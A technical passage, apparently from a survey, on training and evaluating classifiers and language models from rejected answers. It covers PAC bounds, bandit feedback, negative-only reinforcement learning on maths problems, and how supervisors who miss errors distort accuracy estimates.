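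The bound of Liu and Dietterich grows more slowly with K because it assumes more. It concerns a learner that picks, from a given family, the classifier that gives the fewest rejected answers. The learner's error rate is below ε with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of items exceeds

(4/(θε)) × [d(ln 4d + 2 ln K + ln(1/(θε))) + ln(1/δ) + 1], where θ = ln(2/(1 + γ)).

γ is the ambiguity degree, and d is the Natarajan dimension, which measures the family's flexibility as the largest number of items for which it can choose freely between two answers on each item. Weaker supervision affects the formula mainly through the leading factor 1/θ. The table compares that factor with its value for ordinary labels, where γ is 0.

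| Possible answers | Uniform rejections per item | γ | Leading factor relative to ordinary labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.667 | 3.8 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.889 | 12 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.444 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.990 | 137 |

With ten possible answers, a family with d = 10, and a target of 5% error with 95% confidence, the full bound requires about 14,000 items with ordinary labels, 204,000 with one rejection each, or 31,000 with five rejections each. Collecting five rejections per item instead of one saves many items but reduces the total number of rejections only from 204,000 to 157,000, so it is most useful when items are scarce and supervisors are readily available.

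The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- the family includes a classifier that is always right;
- items are independent, and so are the candidate sets once the items and their correct answers are given;
- supervisors never reject a correct answer;
- γ is below 1.

The first assumption explains the slower growth. If some classifier is perfect, a single rejected answer can eliminate a candidate classifier. Otherwise, the learner has to estimate how often each classifier errs, which takes many more replies.

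Because γ describes the worst case, a single wrong answer that supervisors rarely reject can make the bound large. If they reject it only 1% of the time on some items, the leading factor is about 138, however often they reject everything else. Liu and Dietterich's second bound avoids this by replacing θ with the smallest ratio of set error to true error among the imperfect classifiers in the family, so a rarely rejected answer matters only if some classifier often gives it wrongly. An analyst can't compute that ratio without knowing the correct answers. Both bounds give a sufficient number of items, often far more than necessary, so they are more useful for comparing ways to collect data than for setting a budget.

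### Letting the learner propose answers

Under *bandit feedback*, the learner proposes an answer to each item and finds out only whether that answer is right, so each wrong proposal becomes a rejected answer. If the learner proposes answers uniformly at random, this is the random-option procedure from the first section. A learner can propose more informative answers by using what it already knows.

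Daniely, Sabato, Ben-David and Shalev-Shwartz began the theory in 2011 with the *realizable* case, in which some classifier in the family is always right. According to *PAC Learning with Bandit Feedback* (Hanneke, Meng and colleagues, 2026), they showed that learning takes at least d/ε proposals and at most Kd/ε, ignoring logarithmic factors. The upper limit comes from proposing random answers and keeping only the items that get a yes. On average, one proposal in K succeeds, so the learner needs K times as many items as it would with ordinary labels.

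The factor K is unavoidable for some families of classifiers but not for others. Hanneke and colleagues found that this depends on a quantity they call the bandit DS dimension, B. It is calculated from the patterns of answers that classifiers in the family could give to a set of items. Each item contributes the number of other answers it could have while the answers to the remaining items stay the same, and B is the largest total that the family allows. B counts the alternatives that a learner can only rule out one at a time, and the learner needs B/ε proposals, up to logarithmic factors.

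Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of patient and 100 possible diagnoses, and the diagnosis for one kind gives no information about the others. With ordinary labels, a learner needs on the order of 1,000/ε patients in each of the cases below.

| What the family allows | B |
|---|---|
| Any of 100 diagnoses for every kind of patient | 99,000 |
| Any of 100 for ten kinds, one of two for the other 990 | 1,980 |
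| One of two diagnoses for every kind | 1,000 |

In the first case the learner has to guess, because each failed treatment rules out only one of 100 diagnoses. In the second, it has to guess this way for only ten kinds of patient, and it needs about twice as many answers as it would with ordinary labels, instead of a hundred times as many.

The algorithm that achieves this, ListCascade, works without prior knowledge of which answers are plausible. It starts with all K answers on every item's list and proposes one at random. From the items that get a yes, it learns a rule that gives each item a list about half as long. It then proposes answers only from the shorter lists, and repeats the process until each list has one answer. Proposals from a shorter list are correct more often, so later stages need fewer proposals per confirmed answer.

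Very high confidence can require more proposals than B implies. Hanneke and colleagues asked whether (B + ln(1/δ))/ε proposals always suffice, up to a constant. Zhang, Yang and Wang proved that they don't in *Bandit Multiclass PAC Learning* (2026). They constructed families with B = 2n − 1 that need about n/ε proposals at moderate confidence, but n²/ε once δ is as small as e⁻ⁿ. They also showed that families with the same B can need very different numbers of proposals.

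### When no classifier is perfect

In the *agnostic* case, no classifier in the family has to be always right, and the goal is to get within ε of the best one. Ordinary labels then take on the order of d/ε² items. Uniformly random proposals take K times as many, and the same factor is common in other problems with bandit feedback. Erez, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Rates for Bandit PAC Multiclass Classification*, showed that a learner can do better. For a family of N classifiers, their algorithm needs on the order of

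(K⁹ + 1/ε²) × ln(N/δ)

proposals. As ε approaches zero, the second term dominates and the price of seeing only right or wrong shrinks to a constant factor. With ten answers, though, K⁹ is a billion, so the result was of theoretical interest only. Erez, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Multiclass and Sparse Contextual Bandits*, replaced K⁹ with K/ε and proved that the new bound is the best possible, up to logarithmic factors. The table shows the bounds for 100 answers, without constants and logarithms.

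| ε | Ordinary labels, 1/ε² | Adaptive proposals, 1/ε² + K/ε | Random proposals, K/ε² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 1,100 | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.001 | 1,000,000 | 1,100,000 | 100,000,000 |

The table also shows why the factor K seems to disappear in the agnostic setting but not in the realizable one. Finding the plausible answers contributes about K/ε to the total in both settings. In the agnostic setting, the learner must also compare imperfect classifiers that are almost equally good, which adds 1/ε² even with ordinary labels. This second term is larger once ε is below 1/K. The realizable setting doesn't require this comparison, so the search for plausible answers can account for most of the total.

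The 2024 algorithm needs fewer answers for the comparison because it chooses its proposals in two phases. In the first, it proposes random answers and uses the confirmed ones to build a weighted mixture of classifiers. In the second, it proposes a random answer half the time, and otherwise draws a classifier from the mixture and proposes that classifier's answer. If the algorithm had probability W of proposing an answer, a confirmed answer counts 1/W times in the accuracy estimate of every classifier that gives it. This weight keeps the estimates unbiased by making up for the times the algorithm would have proposed something else.

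With uniformly random proposals, W is 1/K and each yes counts K times, so the estimates are very noisy. The mixture keeps W large wherever a classifier in the family is right. For example, if the family has only two classifiers and they disagree on an item, proposing one of their two answers at random makes W equal to 1/2, even if the item has 100 possible answers. For a larger family, Erez and colleagues compute a single mixture that keeps the variance below a constant for every classifier.

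Both this algorithm and ListCascade learn from confirmations and discard rejections, so they suit supervisors who can confirm a correct answer, not those who can only reject and sometimes miss an error. The matching lower bounds apply to any algorithm, so using the rejections as well could save at most logarithmic factors in the worst case. Training on the rejections would also require correcting for the learner's choice of proposals, which makes the rejections uneven.

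### Letting the learner choose a subset

The two strategies can be combined. In *PAC Learning with Query Feedback* (Hutton, Melrod and Shao, 2026), the learner looks at an item and chooses which subset of labels to ask about from a fixed collection of subsets. In the paper's example, a patient has an unknown bacterial infection, and each drug works against a known set of species. Giving a drug reveals whether the bacterium belongs to that set.

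The *query dimension*, D, measures how hard it is to distinguish the remaining answers with the available questions. If the learner can ask about only one answer at a time, distinguishing 100 answers can take 99 questions. If it can ask about any subset, 7 questions are enough, because each one can rule out about half of the remaining answers. D adds up these numbers over items, in the same way as B. For the family that allows any of 100 diagnoses for 1,000 kinds of patient, D is 7,000 when the learner can ask about any subset, while B is 99,000.

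Learning takes at least D/ε questions and at most D²/ε, up to logarithmic factors. The upper limit falls to D/ε when some available question always splits the remaining answers into two parts of similar size. Asking about a large subset gives no information if it contains every remaining answer, since the reply must then be yes.

The algorithm asks only one question per patient, not the seven in a row that halving suggests. It learns to predict the replies by pooling similar patients, then uses its predictions to shorten everyone's list. This is useful for treatments, because a doctor can't give a patient seven drugs and observe each one's effect separately. *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) extends the theory of single proposals to items with several correct answers. The next section covers this case, which matters for language models.

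### Restricting the options on purpose

With 100 classes, single uniform rejections give so little information that training hardly works, as an earlier section reported. Mai and colleagues addressed this by changing how they collect the rejections. Their method, Bias-Induced Constrained Labeling, has five steps:

1. A pretrained encoder, a network that summarises each image as a list of features, processes the training images.
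2. A clustering algorithm sorts the images into as many groups as there are classes.
3. For each cluster, a computer draws four classes at random. Every image in the cluster gets the same four options.
4. A vision-language model sees each image with its four options, in shuffled order, and picks one that doesn't belong to the image.
5. A classifier trains on these rejections with a method that uses the transition matrix, such as forward correction. Five correct labels per class serve to estimate the matrix.

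The table gives the test accuracy of a ResNet-34 in per cent. The first two columns of results use forward correction. For the last column, the same vision-language model named the correct class for each image, and the classifier trained on those names as ordinary labels.

| Dataset | Classes | Simulated uniform rejections | Four fixed options per cluster | Ordinary labels from the same annotator |
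|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 65.0 | 81.2 | 85.1 |
| CIFAR-20 | 20 | 20.5 | 50.8 | 33.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 5.5 | 46.7 | 36.5 |
| TinyImageNet-200 | 200 | 4.0 | 32.2 | 16.5 |

On CIFAR-100, accuracy rose from 5.5% to 46.7%, 10 points higher than with ordinary labels from the same annotator. Ordinary labels remained better only on CIFAR-10. Rejections likely worked better on CIFAR-100 because the annotator makes many mistakes when picking the right class out of 100 but very few when rejecting one of four. Only 0.026% of its CIFAR-100 rejections were wrong.

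The comparison with ordinary labels is unequal because the rejection method also received 500 correct labels on CIFAR-100 and 1,000 on TinyImageNet-200, along with the encoder's clusters. Those resources could improve training on ordinary labels too.

Most of the new information probably comes from the clusters, not the annotator's judgment. Mai and colleagues calculate that a rejection on CIFAR-100 gives about 2.07 bits about the correct class, compared with a theoretical 0.0145 bits for a uniform rejection. Each class is on the lists of about four of the 100 clusters, so a rejection of "whale" narrows the image's source to those few. The encoder had already grouped similar images before any labels were rejected.

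One of their own tests supports this reading. On CIFAR-20, they grouped the images by true class and gave each class four options, all wrong. Forward correction reached 68.9% accuracy when the vision-language model chose which option to reject and 69.8% when a program chose one at random. They conclude that the gain comes from the restricted options rather than the annotator's preferences. But the program never looked at the images, so only the options' dependence on the true class could have made its labels informative.

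In the practical version, the options depend on the cluster instead. With four random options out of 100, the list includes the correct class for about 4% of images. An annotator who rejected one option without looking at the image would reject the correct class about 1% of the time, so about 99% of rejections would be valid. Training on only the clusters and the five correct labels per class would show how much the annotator's rejections add.

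Accuracy also depends on the quality of the clusters. On CIFAR-20, accuracy was about 70% with groups based on the true classes but 51% with the encoder's clusters. On CIFAR-100, using 150 clusters instead of 100 lowered accuracy from 46.7% to 37.0%. Three or four options worked best on every dataset, and accuracy fell steadily as the lists grew longer.

The theory in the previous section helps explain why the method needs some correct labels. Most wrong answers are never on an item's list, so the ambiguity degree is 1 and Liu and Dietterich's bound guarantees nothing. As in the disease registry, learning is possible because the analyst knows roughly how often each label is rejected for items of each class. Methods that assume uniform rejections can't use that knowledge, and restricting the options on CIFAR-100 did not improve gradient ascent on the uniform estimator.

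The method's use is limited for questions that supervisors can't answer, because it needs a few correct answers of every kind and an encoder that already groups items by their correct answers. Mai and colleagues name using human annotators and relying less on correct labels as the next steps.

They justify restricting the options with Fano's inequality, a standard limit on how accurately anyone can guess an answer from incomplete information. In their version, the error rate of a trained classifier is at least

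[H(Y | Ȳ) − I(Y; X) − 1] / log₂(K − 1),

where H(Y | Ȳ) is the uncertainty about the correct class after seeing the rejection, and I(Y; X) is the information that the image gives about the class, both in bits. Fewer options usually make H(Y | Ȳ) smaller, which lowers this minimum. But a lower minimum doesn't mean a lower error rate, so the argument can't establish that one way of collecting rejections is better than another.

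The bound is also too weak to matter here. Its proof starts from a limit on how well the class can be guessed from the image, and that limit is the same for every kind of label. The proof then replaces the initial uncertainty about the class with the smaller H(Y | Ȳ), so more informative labels only loosen the limit. When the image determines the class, as it nearly always does in these datasets, the minimum it gives is below zero for both uniform and restricted rejections.

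Restricting the options doesn't always reduce the uncertainty. Mai and colleagues construct a case with ten classes in which keeping four options per class raises it from 1.20 to 3.05 bits, because the dropped options are the informative ones. But keeping four random options lowered it in every one of 10,000 simulated matrices for each of three sizes. The measurements on CIFAR-10 are better evidence for their explanation. The remaining uncertainty was 2.20 bits with fixed options, where accuracy was 81%, 3.17 bits with uniform rejections, where it was 65%, and 3.24 bits with human rejections, where it was 39%.

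## Training language models on rejected answers

The methods so far assume a list of K possible answers, but a language model answers in free text, and nobody can list everything it might write. Even a contest question whose answer is a whole number from 0 to 999 has 1,000 possible answers, and by the formula in the first section, rejecting one wrong number at random conveys 0.0014 bits of information. Free text allows so many more answers that a random rejection conveys almost no information.

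Rejections can still teach a language model something, because the model already assigns much higher probabilities to some answers than to others. Suppose it assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05 to four answers, and the supervisor rejects the first. Removing that answer and rescaling the rest gives 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. This rejection conveys one bit of information, because it removes half of the probability. Rejecting the fourth answer would have conveyed 0.07 bits. A model that proposes its own answers mostly proposes likely ones, so rejecting them is far more informative than rejecting answers chosen at random.

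The second answer is twice as probable as the third both before and after the rejection, so the model's earlier probabilities alone determine which remaining answer is most probable. If the fourth answer is correct, the supervisor has to reject the other three in turn, which raises the fourth answer's probability from 0.05 to 0.1, then to 0.25 and finally to 1. If the model assigns the correct answer zero probability, no number of rejections on that question will make the model produce it.

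Learning also depends on generalisation across questions. In the earlier sections, similar items shared an answer. Two algebra problems rarely have the same answer, but they may share a method, so training a model on a rejected solution that mishandles a minus sign can make it less likely to repeat that mistake on other problems.

### Penalising only the wrong answers

In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a model writes several solutions to each problem, and a program compares their final answers with an answer key. Training then makes the matching solutions more probable and the others less probable. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) separated these two parts of training by training one copy of a model only on its correct solutions and another only on its wrong ones. They used two small open models,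 Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B, and trained them on 7,500 competition problems from MATH, with eight solutions per problem in each round.

A solution is a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. The program rejects the solution as a whole, so training penalises every token in it, including those in correct steps. For a token with probability p in a rejected solution, one training step lowers its score in proportion to p(1 − p) and raises the score of every other token v in proportion to p × π_v, where π_v is the probability of v. The table shows the result for the four probabilities above, with each answer treated as a single token and a step size of one.

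| Probability before | Change in score | Probability after one step | Exact rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (rejected) | −0.25 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.30 | +0.15 | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| 0.15 | +0.075 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| 0.05 | +0.025 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The step favours the second answer slightly more than the rejection justifies, making it 2.16 times as probable as the third instead of twice as probable. If the second answer is also wrong, the model will soon propose it and the program will reject it.

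This step points in the same direction as a step on the −ln(1 − p) loss from an earlier section, but it is only 1 − p times as large, so it hardly changes the probability of a token that starts at 0.99. Zhu and colleagues see this as an advantage, because nearly certain tokens in a wrong solution are mostly ordinary grammar and notation. But it also means that the step hardly corrects a mistake that the model makes with 99% confidence.

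They measured results with *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of k solutions is correct. The table shows pass@k in per cent for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH test problems and on AIME 2025, a harder contest with 30 problems. PPO and GRPO are standard algorithms that learn from both correct and incorrect solutions.

| Training | MATH, k = 1 | k = 16 | k = 256 | AIME, k = 1 | k = 16 | k = 256 |
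|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 91.6 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 22.2 | 46.7 |
| Correct solutions only | 74.1 | 86.2 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 21.7 | 43.3 |
| Wrong solutions only | 75.7 | 92.4 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 29.3 | 53.3 |
| Both, PPO | 76.6 | 91.7 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 26.6 | 43.3 |
| Both, GRPO | 76.3 | 90.6 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 28.4 | 50.0 |
| Both, correct ones at one tenth weight | 76.6 | 92.4 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 29.7 | 56.7 |

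Training only with penalties for wrong answers raised accuracy on MATH from 63.2% to 75.7%, almost as much as PPO did. The share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts stayed at 96.9%, so the model became more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes. Training only on correct solutions lowered that share to 91.2%, because it concentrated probability on the solutions it happened to reinforce. The rise on AIME from 46.7% to 53.3% is a difference of two problems.

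Penalties brought out an ability that Qwen3-4B already had. The model can reason at length before answering, but Zhu and colleagues trained it with that mode switched off. After training with penalties alone, it scored 94.0% on MATH, compared with 94.5% before this training with the mode switched on.

The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because PPO and GRPO used a term that keeps the model close to its starting point, while the one-sided methods omitted it because they did better without it. Zhu and colleagues also report that negative-only training gets noticeably worse after hundreds of steps, but the version that gives correct solutions a tenth of the weight does not. A supervisor who can only reject answers can't support that version, because it requires confirming that some solutions are correct.

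### When the model rarely finds a correct answer

In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on tasks where the model starts with little ability. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics and, separately, on SynLogic, a collection of synthetic logic puzzles. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model and test | Before | Wrong only | Correct only | Both |
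|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH500 | 40.8 | 68.7 | 70.3 | 71.0 |
| Qwen, SynLogic | 1.5 | 1.5 | 24.8 | 42.6 |
| Llama, MATH500 | 32.5 | 36.9 | 35.7 | 38.6 |
| Llama, SynLogic | 0.8 | 0.0 | 13.0 | 21.0 |

On the puzzles, penalties achieved nothing, while training on the rare correct solutions worked well. The rescaling calculation predicts this. If the correct answer has a probability of 0.001 and the supervisor rejects a wrong answer whose probability is 0.01, the correct answer's probability rises only to 0.00101. The rest of the freed probability goes to other wrong answers, whereas a single confirmation would have identified the correct one.

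Wu and colleagues conclude that negative-only training works when the model is already capable in the domain, as measured by pass@k. Llama is a partial exception. They class it as weak in mathematics, but penalties alone raised its score by 4.4 points, compared with 6.1 for rewards and penalties together. A model that solves a third of the problems already produces many correct solutions, so the failures of negative-only training on puzzles it almost never solves are stronger evidence for their conclusion.

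Wu and colleagues' implementation may also have made penalties look worse on the puzzles. Their algorithm, DAPO, scores each solution relative to the others for the same problem. When every solution is wrong, all the scores are zero, so the model learns nothing from them. Wu and colleagues appear to have kept this scoring when they removed the correct solutions, whereas Zhu and colleagues gave every wrong solution the same fixed penalty. On puzzles with a success rate near 1%, most groups of solutions would have been entirely wrong and so produced no penalties. Testing fixed penalties on these puzzles would show whether the scoring made a difference, though the rescaling calculation gives little reason to expect a large gain.

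*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) makes the more general claim that negative feedback suffices because eliminating errors moves probability towards correct responses. It argues that errors are discrete and can be enumerated, while good responses are continuous and depend on context. That may describe a short list of forbidden behaviours, but a mathematics problem usually has one correct number and endless wrong ones. Eliminating wrong answers then helps only if most of the model's remaining probability is already on the correct one.

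Groups without a single correct solution are common even in mathematics. In *Don't Waste Mistakes*, Feng, Jain and colleagues (2025) sampled 16 solutions per problem while training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and nearly 45% of the groups were entirely wrong early on. GRPO and DAPO learn nothing from such groups. To use them, Feng and colleagues model the chance that an answer is correct as p/D, where p is the model's probability for the answer and 1/D is the number of correct answers. The loss for a rejection is then −ln(1 − p/D), which is the familiar −ln(1 − p) when only one answer is correct. This loss penalises confident mistakes most. With one correct answer, a mistake with a probability of 0.5 gets 19 times the weight of one with a probability of 0.05.

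D is unknown for a problem that the model has never solved, so Feng and colleagues set it to twice the highest probability in the group. They also average the probability per token, since long solutions would otherwise all have probabilities near zero. Suppose two wrong solutions have average token probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6. D is then 1.6, and the penalties are 1 and 0.6 before scaling. The algorithm then subtracts the group's average, which turns the smaller penalty into a small reward. Training therefore makes the second solution more probable, even though it is known to be wrong, in order to move the model away from the first. On MATH, the method raised accuracy from 54.1% to 56.6% for Llama and from 67.1% to 68.6% for a small Qwen model, averaged over two runs, with larger gains on the harder problems.

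### Recovering the correct answers by subtraction

Rejected answers determine the correct ones if the supervisor rejects every wrong answer and the analyst knows how often the model succeeds. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *NFT*, built a training method on this fact, called Negative-aware Fine-Tuning. For a given question, everything the model writes is a mixture of correct and wrong answers:

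(all answers) = r × (correct answers) + (1 − r) × (wrong answers),

where r is the success rate and each bracket stands for a probability distribution. The distribution of correct answers is the target for training, and rearranging the equation gives it without anyone having to look at a correct answer. Suppose that the second and fourth of the four answers above are both correct, so r is 0.35.

| Answer | Share of everything written | Share rejected | Remainder | Target (remainder ÷ 0.35) |
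|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.14 |

A program can't tabulate every possible text, so the method works through a loss on each rejected answer:

−ln[(1 − r × R)/(1 − r)],

where R is the answer's new probability divided by its old one. The expression inside the logarithm is the new model's implied probability of the answer among wrong answers, relative to the old model's. Lowering R makes the rejected answer less probable in the target and the loss smaller. Chen and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, minimising this loss on wrong answers alone yields exactly the distribution of correct answers.

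A rejection alone doesn't give the success rate, r. Chen and colleagues estimate it from the share of sampled solutions that match the answer key, and drop questions where all or none of the solutions match. A supervisor who misses errors would overestimate r, and the missed errors would stay in the target.

The practical method also trains on correct answers. It raised the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on six mathematics benchmarks from 31.6 to 51.7, compared with 48.3 for training on correct answers alone. For the larger Qwen2.5-32B, the scores were 29.6 before training, 52.8 with correct answers alone and 59.2 with both. Chen and colleagues attribute about 80% of the larger model's gain to correct answers and 20% to wrong ones. This split counts any gain that either kind of feedback could have produced as a gain from correct answers. Zhu and colleagues found that training on wrong answers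 alone achieved 93% of PPO's gain on MATH, so either kind of feedback can produce much of the same gain when the model is already strong.

Chen and colleagues also prove that their method and GRPO take identical training steps if the questions are suitably weighted and the model has not changed since it wrote the answers. In that sense, ordinary reinforcement learning already performs this subtraction.

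### Which wrong answers teach most

A solution with a formatting slip and one that misapplies a theorem both count as wrong, but they may not be equally useful for training. In *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, Di, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model to write solutions that look sound but end in a wrong answer. They rewarded it for proper format, a final answer that differs from the answer key, a high score from a model that rates reasoning, and coherent steps. They then took other models that had already been through reinforcement learning and trained them to prefer their own correct solutions to these plausible wrong ones. The table gives the average accuracy over seven benchmarks, in per cent.

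| Model | After reinforcement learning | Plus ordinary wrong answers | Plus plausible wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.43 | 38.86 | 39.89 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.14 | 28.28 | 32.69 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.53 | 24.01 | 24.77 |

Training on plausible errors gave better results than training on ordinary ones in every row of the table, and ordinary ones made the models worse. But the improvement over reinforcement learning is only 0.2 to 0.6 points, which could be chance. The paper's abstract gives an average improvement of 2.03%, which doesn't match the table. The evidence that the choice of wrong answers matters is stronger than the evidence that this method adds much.

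The results depend heavily on the rejections being right. When Di and colleagues removed the requirement that a rejected solution have a wrong final answer, correct solutions could be rejected too. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks then fell from 34.5% to 27.0%, below the untrained model's 33.3%.

The most useful errors for training were also the hardest to recognise. In one example, the model that rates reasoning scored a plausible wrong solution higher than the correct one, and an ordinary wrong solution far lower. Di and colleagues could use such errors because they had the answer key. A supervisor without one would probably reject the ordinary errors but accept many of the plausible ones.

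### Checkers that hold the answer key

In all of these experiments, the rejections came from programs that had the correct answers or exact rules for testing them. If the correct answer is 42 and the model outputs 41, the program rejects the solution without checking the reasoning. Such a program misses few wrong final answers, but it can still miss bad reasoning. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) notes that rewards in mathematics typically ignore the intermediate steps and that a program may misread an answer, while rewards for code rely on tests that can't cover everything.

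The experiments show that the learning algorithm needs no correct answers. The negative-only training of Zhu and colleagues uses the answer key only to decide which solutions to penalise. A supervisor who rejected every wrong solution and stayed silent on the rest would produce the same training run. The results therefore also apply to supervisors who can't solve the problem but recognise every error. They provide little evidence about a supervisor who catches only some errors, because training would shift some of the probability from rejected answers to the errors the supervisor missed.

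It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the rejections. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with random rewards, and its accuracy on MATH500 rose from 40.8% to 57.5%. This was more than half of the gain from correct rewards, and rewarding wrong answers worked about as well. The same random rewards lowered Llama's accuracy from 32.5% to 26.8%. Qwen had probably seen some of the test problems, because it could complete 21% of them word for word when given the first 60%. Wu and colleagues found similar effects on a set of tasks without such signs, and think the model's existing ability is the better explanation. Either way, a gain on mathematics with a Qwen model is weak evidence that the model learned anything from a supervisor's judgments. Training Zhu and colleagues' model with penalties on randomly chosen solutions would give a baseline.

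A supervisor who can't answer the questions also can't easily tell whether the model is in the position of Qwen on MATH or of Qwen on SynLogic, because measuring pass@k requires someone who recognises correct answers or who misses no wrong ones. The models in these experiments had between 3 and 32 billion parameters and were much weaker than the best current models, which can sometimes solve far harder problems. Rejections could therefore help on a wider range of questions, but this doesn't show which questions those are.

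### When several answers are correct

Open-ended questions often have more than one correct answer. A theorem can have many proofs, and many programs can meet the same specification. A "yes" to one answer then doesn't rule out the others, though a "no" still rules out the proposed answer. *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers*, published in November 2026, works out what a learner can achieve when each question has at most ℓ correct answers and any one of them counts as a success. It compares three kinds of feedback: the full set of correct answers, a yes or no about the learner's own proposal, and a demonstration, which is one correct answer chosen by someone else.

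For a finite list of possible answers, the paper proves that a family of rules is learnable from yes-or-no replies exactly when it is learnable from full sets, whether or not some rule in the family is always right. Learnability depends on how often the rules conflict, meaning that their possible sets for a question have no answer in common. If every rule accepts either {1, 2} or {1, 3} on each question, the learner can always answer 1 and needs no data. Let d be the largest number of questions on which the family can combine conflicting sets in every possible way. Learning is possible when d is finite. If some rule in the family is always right, learning from full sets requires about d/ε questions for an error of ε, and the bound for yes-or-no replies is about K × d/ε, ignoring logarithms.

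A rejection can also teach something that no number of correct examples can. In one of the paper's examples, every rule but one accepts answer 1 on every question, along with either 2 or 3, depending on the question. The remaining rule accepts 2 and 3 but not 1 on every question. The learner only needs to propose 1 once. If the answer is accepted, it can always answer 1, and if it is rejected, it can always answer 2. But if the learner only sees correct answers from someone who never gives 1, it sees a mixture of 2s and 3s. That mixture fits both cases, so the learner can't learn which answer is safe on a new question.

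The factor K makes the result for finite lists useless for free text. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, there are about 10^518 possible texts of 100 tokens, and K is that number. The bound for full sets grows only with the logarithm of K, about 1,200 here, but the bound for yes-or-no replies grows with K itself. The yes-or-no bound comes from proposing answers at random. A language model can need far fewer replies only if its proposals are already concentrated roughly around the correct answers, which the theory doesn't describe.

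When there are infinitely many possible answers, the paper characterises learning from full sets and from demonstrations, but not from yes-or-no replies. Full sets suffice if and only if the packed dimension is finite. This dimension measures the number of questions on which the family contains many separate conflicts, where a conflict is a group of at most ℓ + 1 rules with no answer in common. Demonstrations suffice if and only if the rules formed by intersecting up to ℓ + 1 members of the family are learnable from full sets.

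The match between full sets and yes-or-no replies can't hold in general for infinite answer spaces. Suppose one unknown whole number is the correct answer to every question. A learner who sees the number once has learned it, but a learner who gets only yes-or-no replies has to guess it, and no fixed number of guesses is enough for every possible number.

The paper's results also require a common limit on the number of correct answers per question. The paper proves that if every question has finitely many correct answers but there is no common limit, no single dimension of this type separates learnable families from unlearnable ones, whether the feedback is full sets or demonstrations. There is no obvious limit of this kind when the answers are proofs or programs.

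### Turning open tasks into lists

One way around these difficulties is to replace an open question with a choice from a list. Suppose a large system has failed and an AI model has to find out why. Nobody can list every possible explanation, but the system has 12 components, each with its own engineering team. The model names a component, and an analyst asks a randomly chosen team whether the fault is in that team's component. K is now 12, and the estimators from the earlier sections apply.

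Choosing from the list is easier than answering the original question. A model that names the right component 80% of the time may still propose a wrong repair, so its accuracy on the list is an upper limit on its accuracy at explaining the fault. Further lists can locate the fault more precisely. If each component has 20 modules and each module has 50 functions, there are 12,000 possible locations. Asking about one option at a time at each level finds the right function after at most 11 + 19 + 49 = 79 rejections. But people answering at the lower levels must be able to judge individual modules and functions, and the lists still don't identify the repair.

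Teams also have a reason to deny responsibility. If each team denies a fifth of the faults in its own component, about 1.8% of all rejections are mistaken. If the denials are also unrelated to how hard the fault was to find, a model with a true accuracy of 80% appears 65% accurate, by the formula in the section on mistaken rejections.

Some faults don't belong to any single team. Two components may each work as designed but use different units, so that changing either one would repair the system. If both teams accept the fault, there are two correct answers, but the estimators assume exactly one. With c correct answers out of K, a random rejection hits a wrong answer with probability 1/(K − c) instead of 1/(K − 1), so the formula overestimates the error rate. With 12 components and two correct answers, it estimates an accuracy of 80% as 78%. The more likely outcome is worse. Each team can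 truthfully say that its component meets its specification, and then every answer on the list looks wrong. An option for faults between components would help, but some team would have to be responsible for judging it.

When a problem doesn't come with a list of possible answers, the model can generate one by solving the problem several times and listing the different final answers. The list includes the correct answer only if at least one solution reaches it. Before further training, 16 solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-7B included a correct one for 92% of the MATH problems but only 22% of the AIME problems. On most of the AIME problems, a supervisor who rejected every wrong answer would therefore have none left.

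The steps of a single solution can also serve as a list. If a supervisor can say that step 7 is wrong, training can penalise that step and not the six before it, instead of penalising every token. Feng and colleagues note that judging intermediate steps takes a lot of labour and that researchers have done little work on automating it accurately. Judging steps is also harder for the supervisor, who has to locate the error instead of only noticing that the final answer can't be right.

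## Wrong answers that supervisors fail to reject

A supervisor can be called reliable because the answers they reject really are wrong, or because they reject most wrong answers. Yin and colleagues use the first meaning when they say that specialists make judgments in their own field "with high precision". A referee who never rejects a sound proof is reliable in that sense, even if they fail to reject nine out of ten faulty ones.

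If supervisors are reliable only in the first sense, their rejections give no more than an upper limit on accuracy. Suppose they judge 1,000 of a model's own answers and correctly reject 100. At least 100 answers are wrong, so accuracy is at most 90%. Turning that limit into an estimate requires the rejection recall, ρ, the share of wrong answers that supervisors reject. If the model's accuracy is A, supervisors reject a share R = (1 − A) × ρ of all its answers, so

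A = 1 − R/ρ.

| Rejection recall | Accuracy if supervisors reject 10% | Accuracy if they reject 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 96% |
| 0.2 | 50% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 80% |

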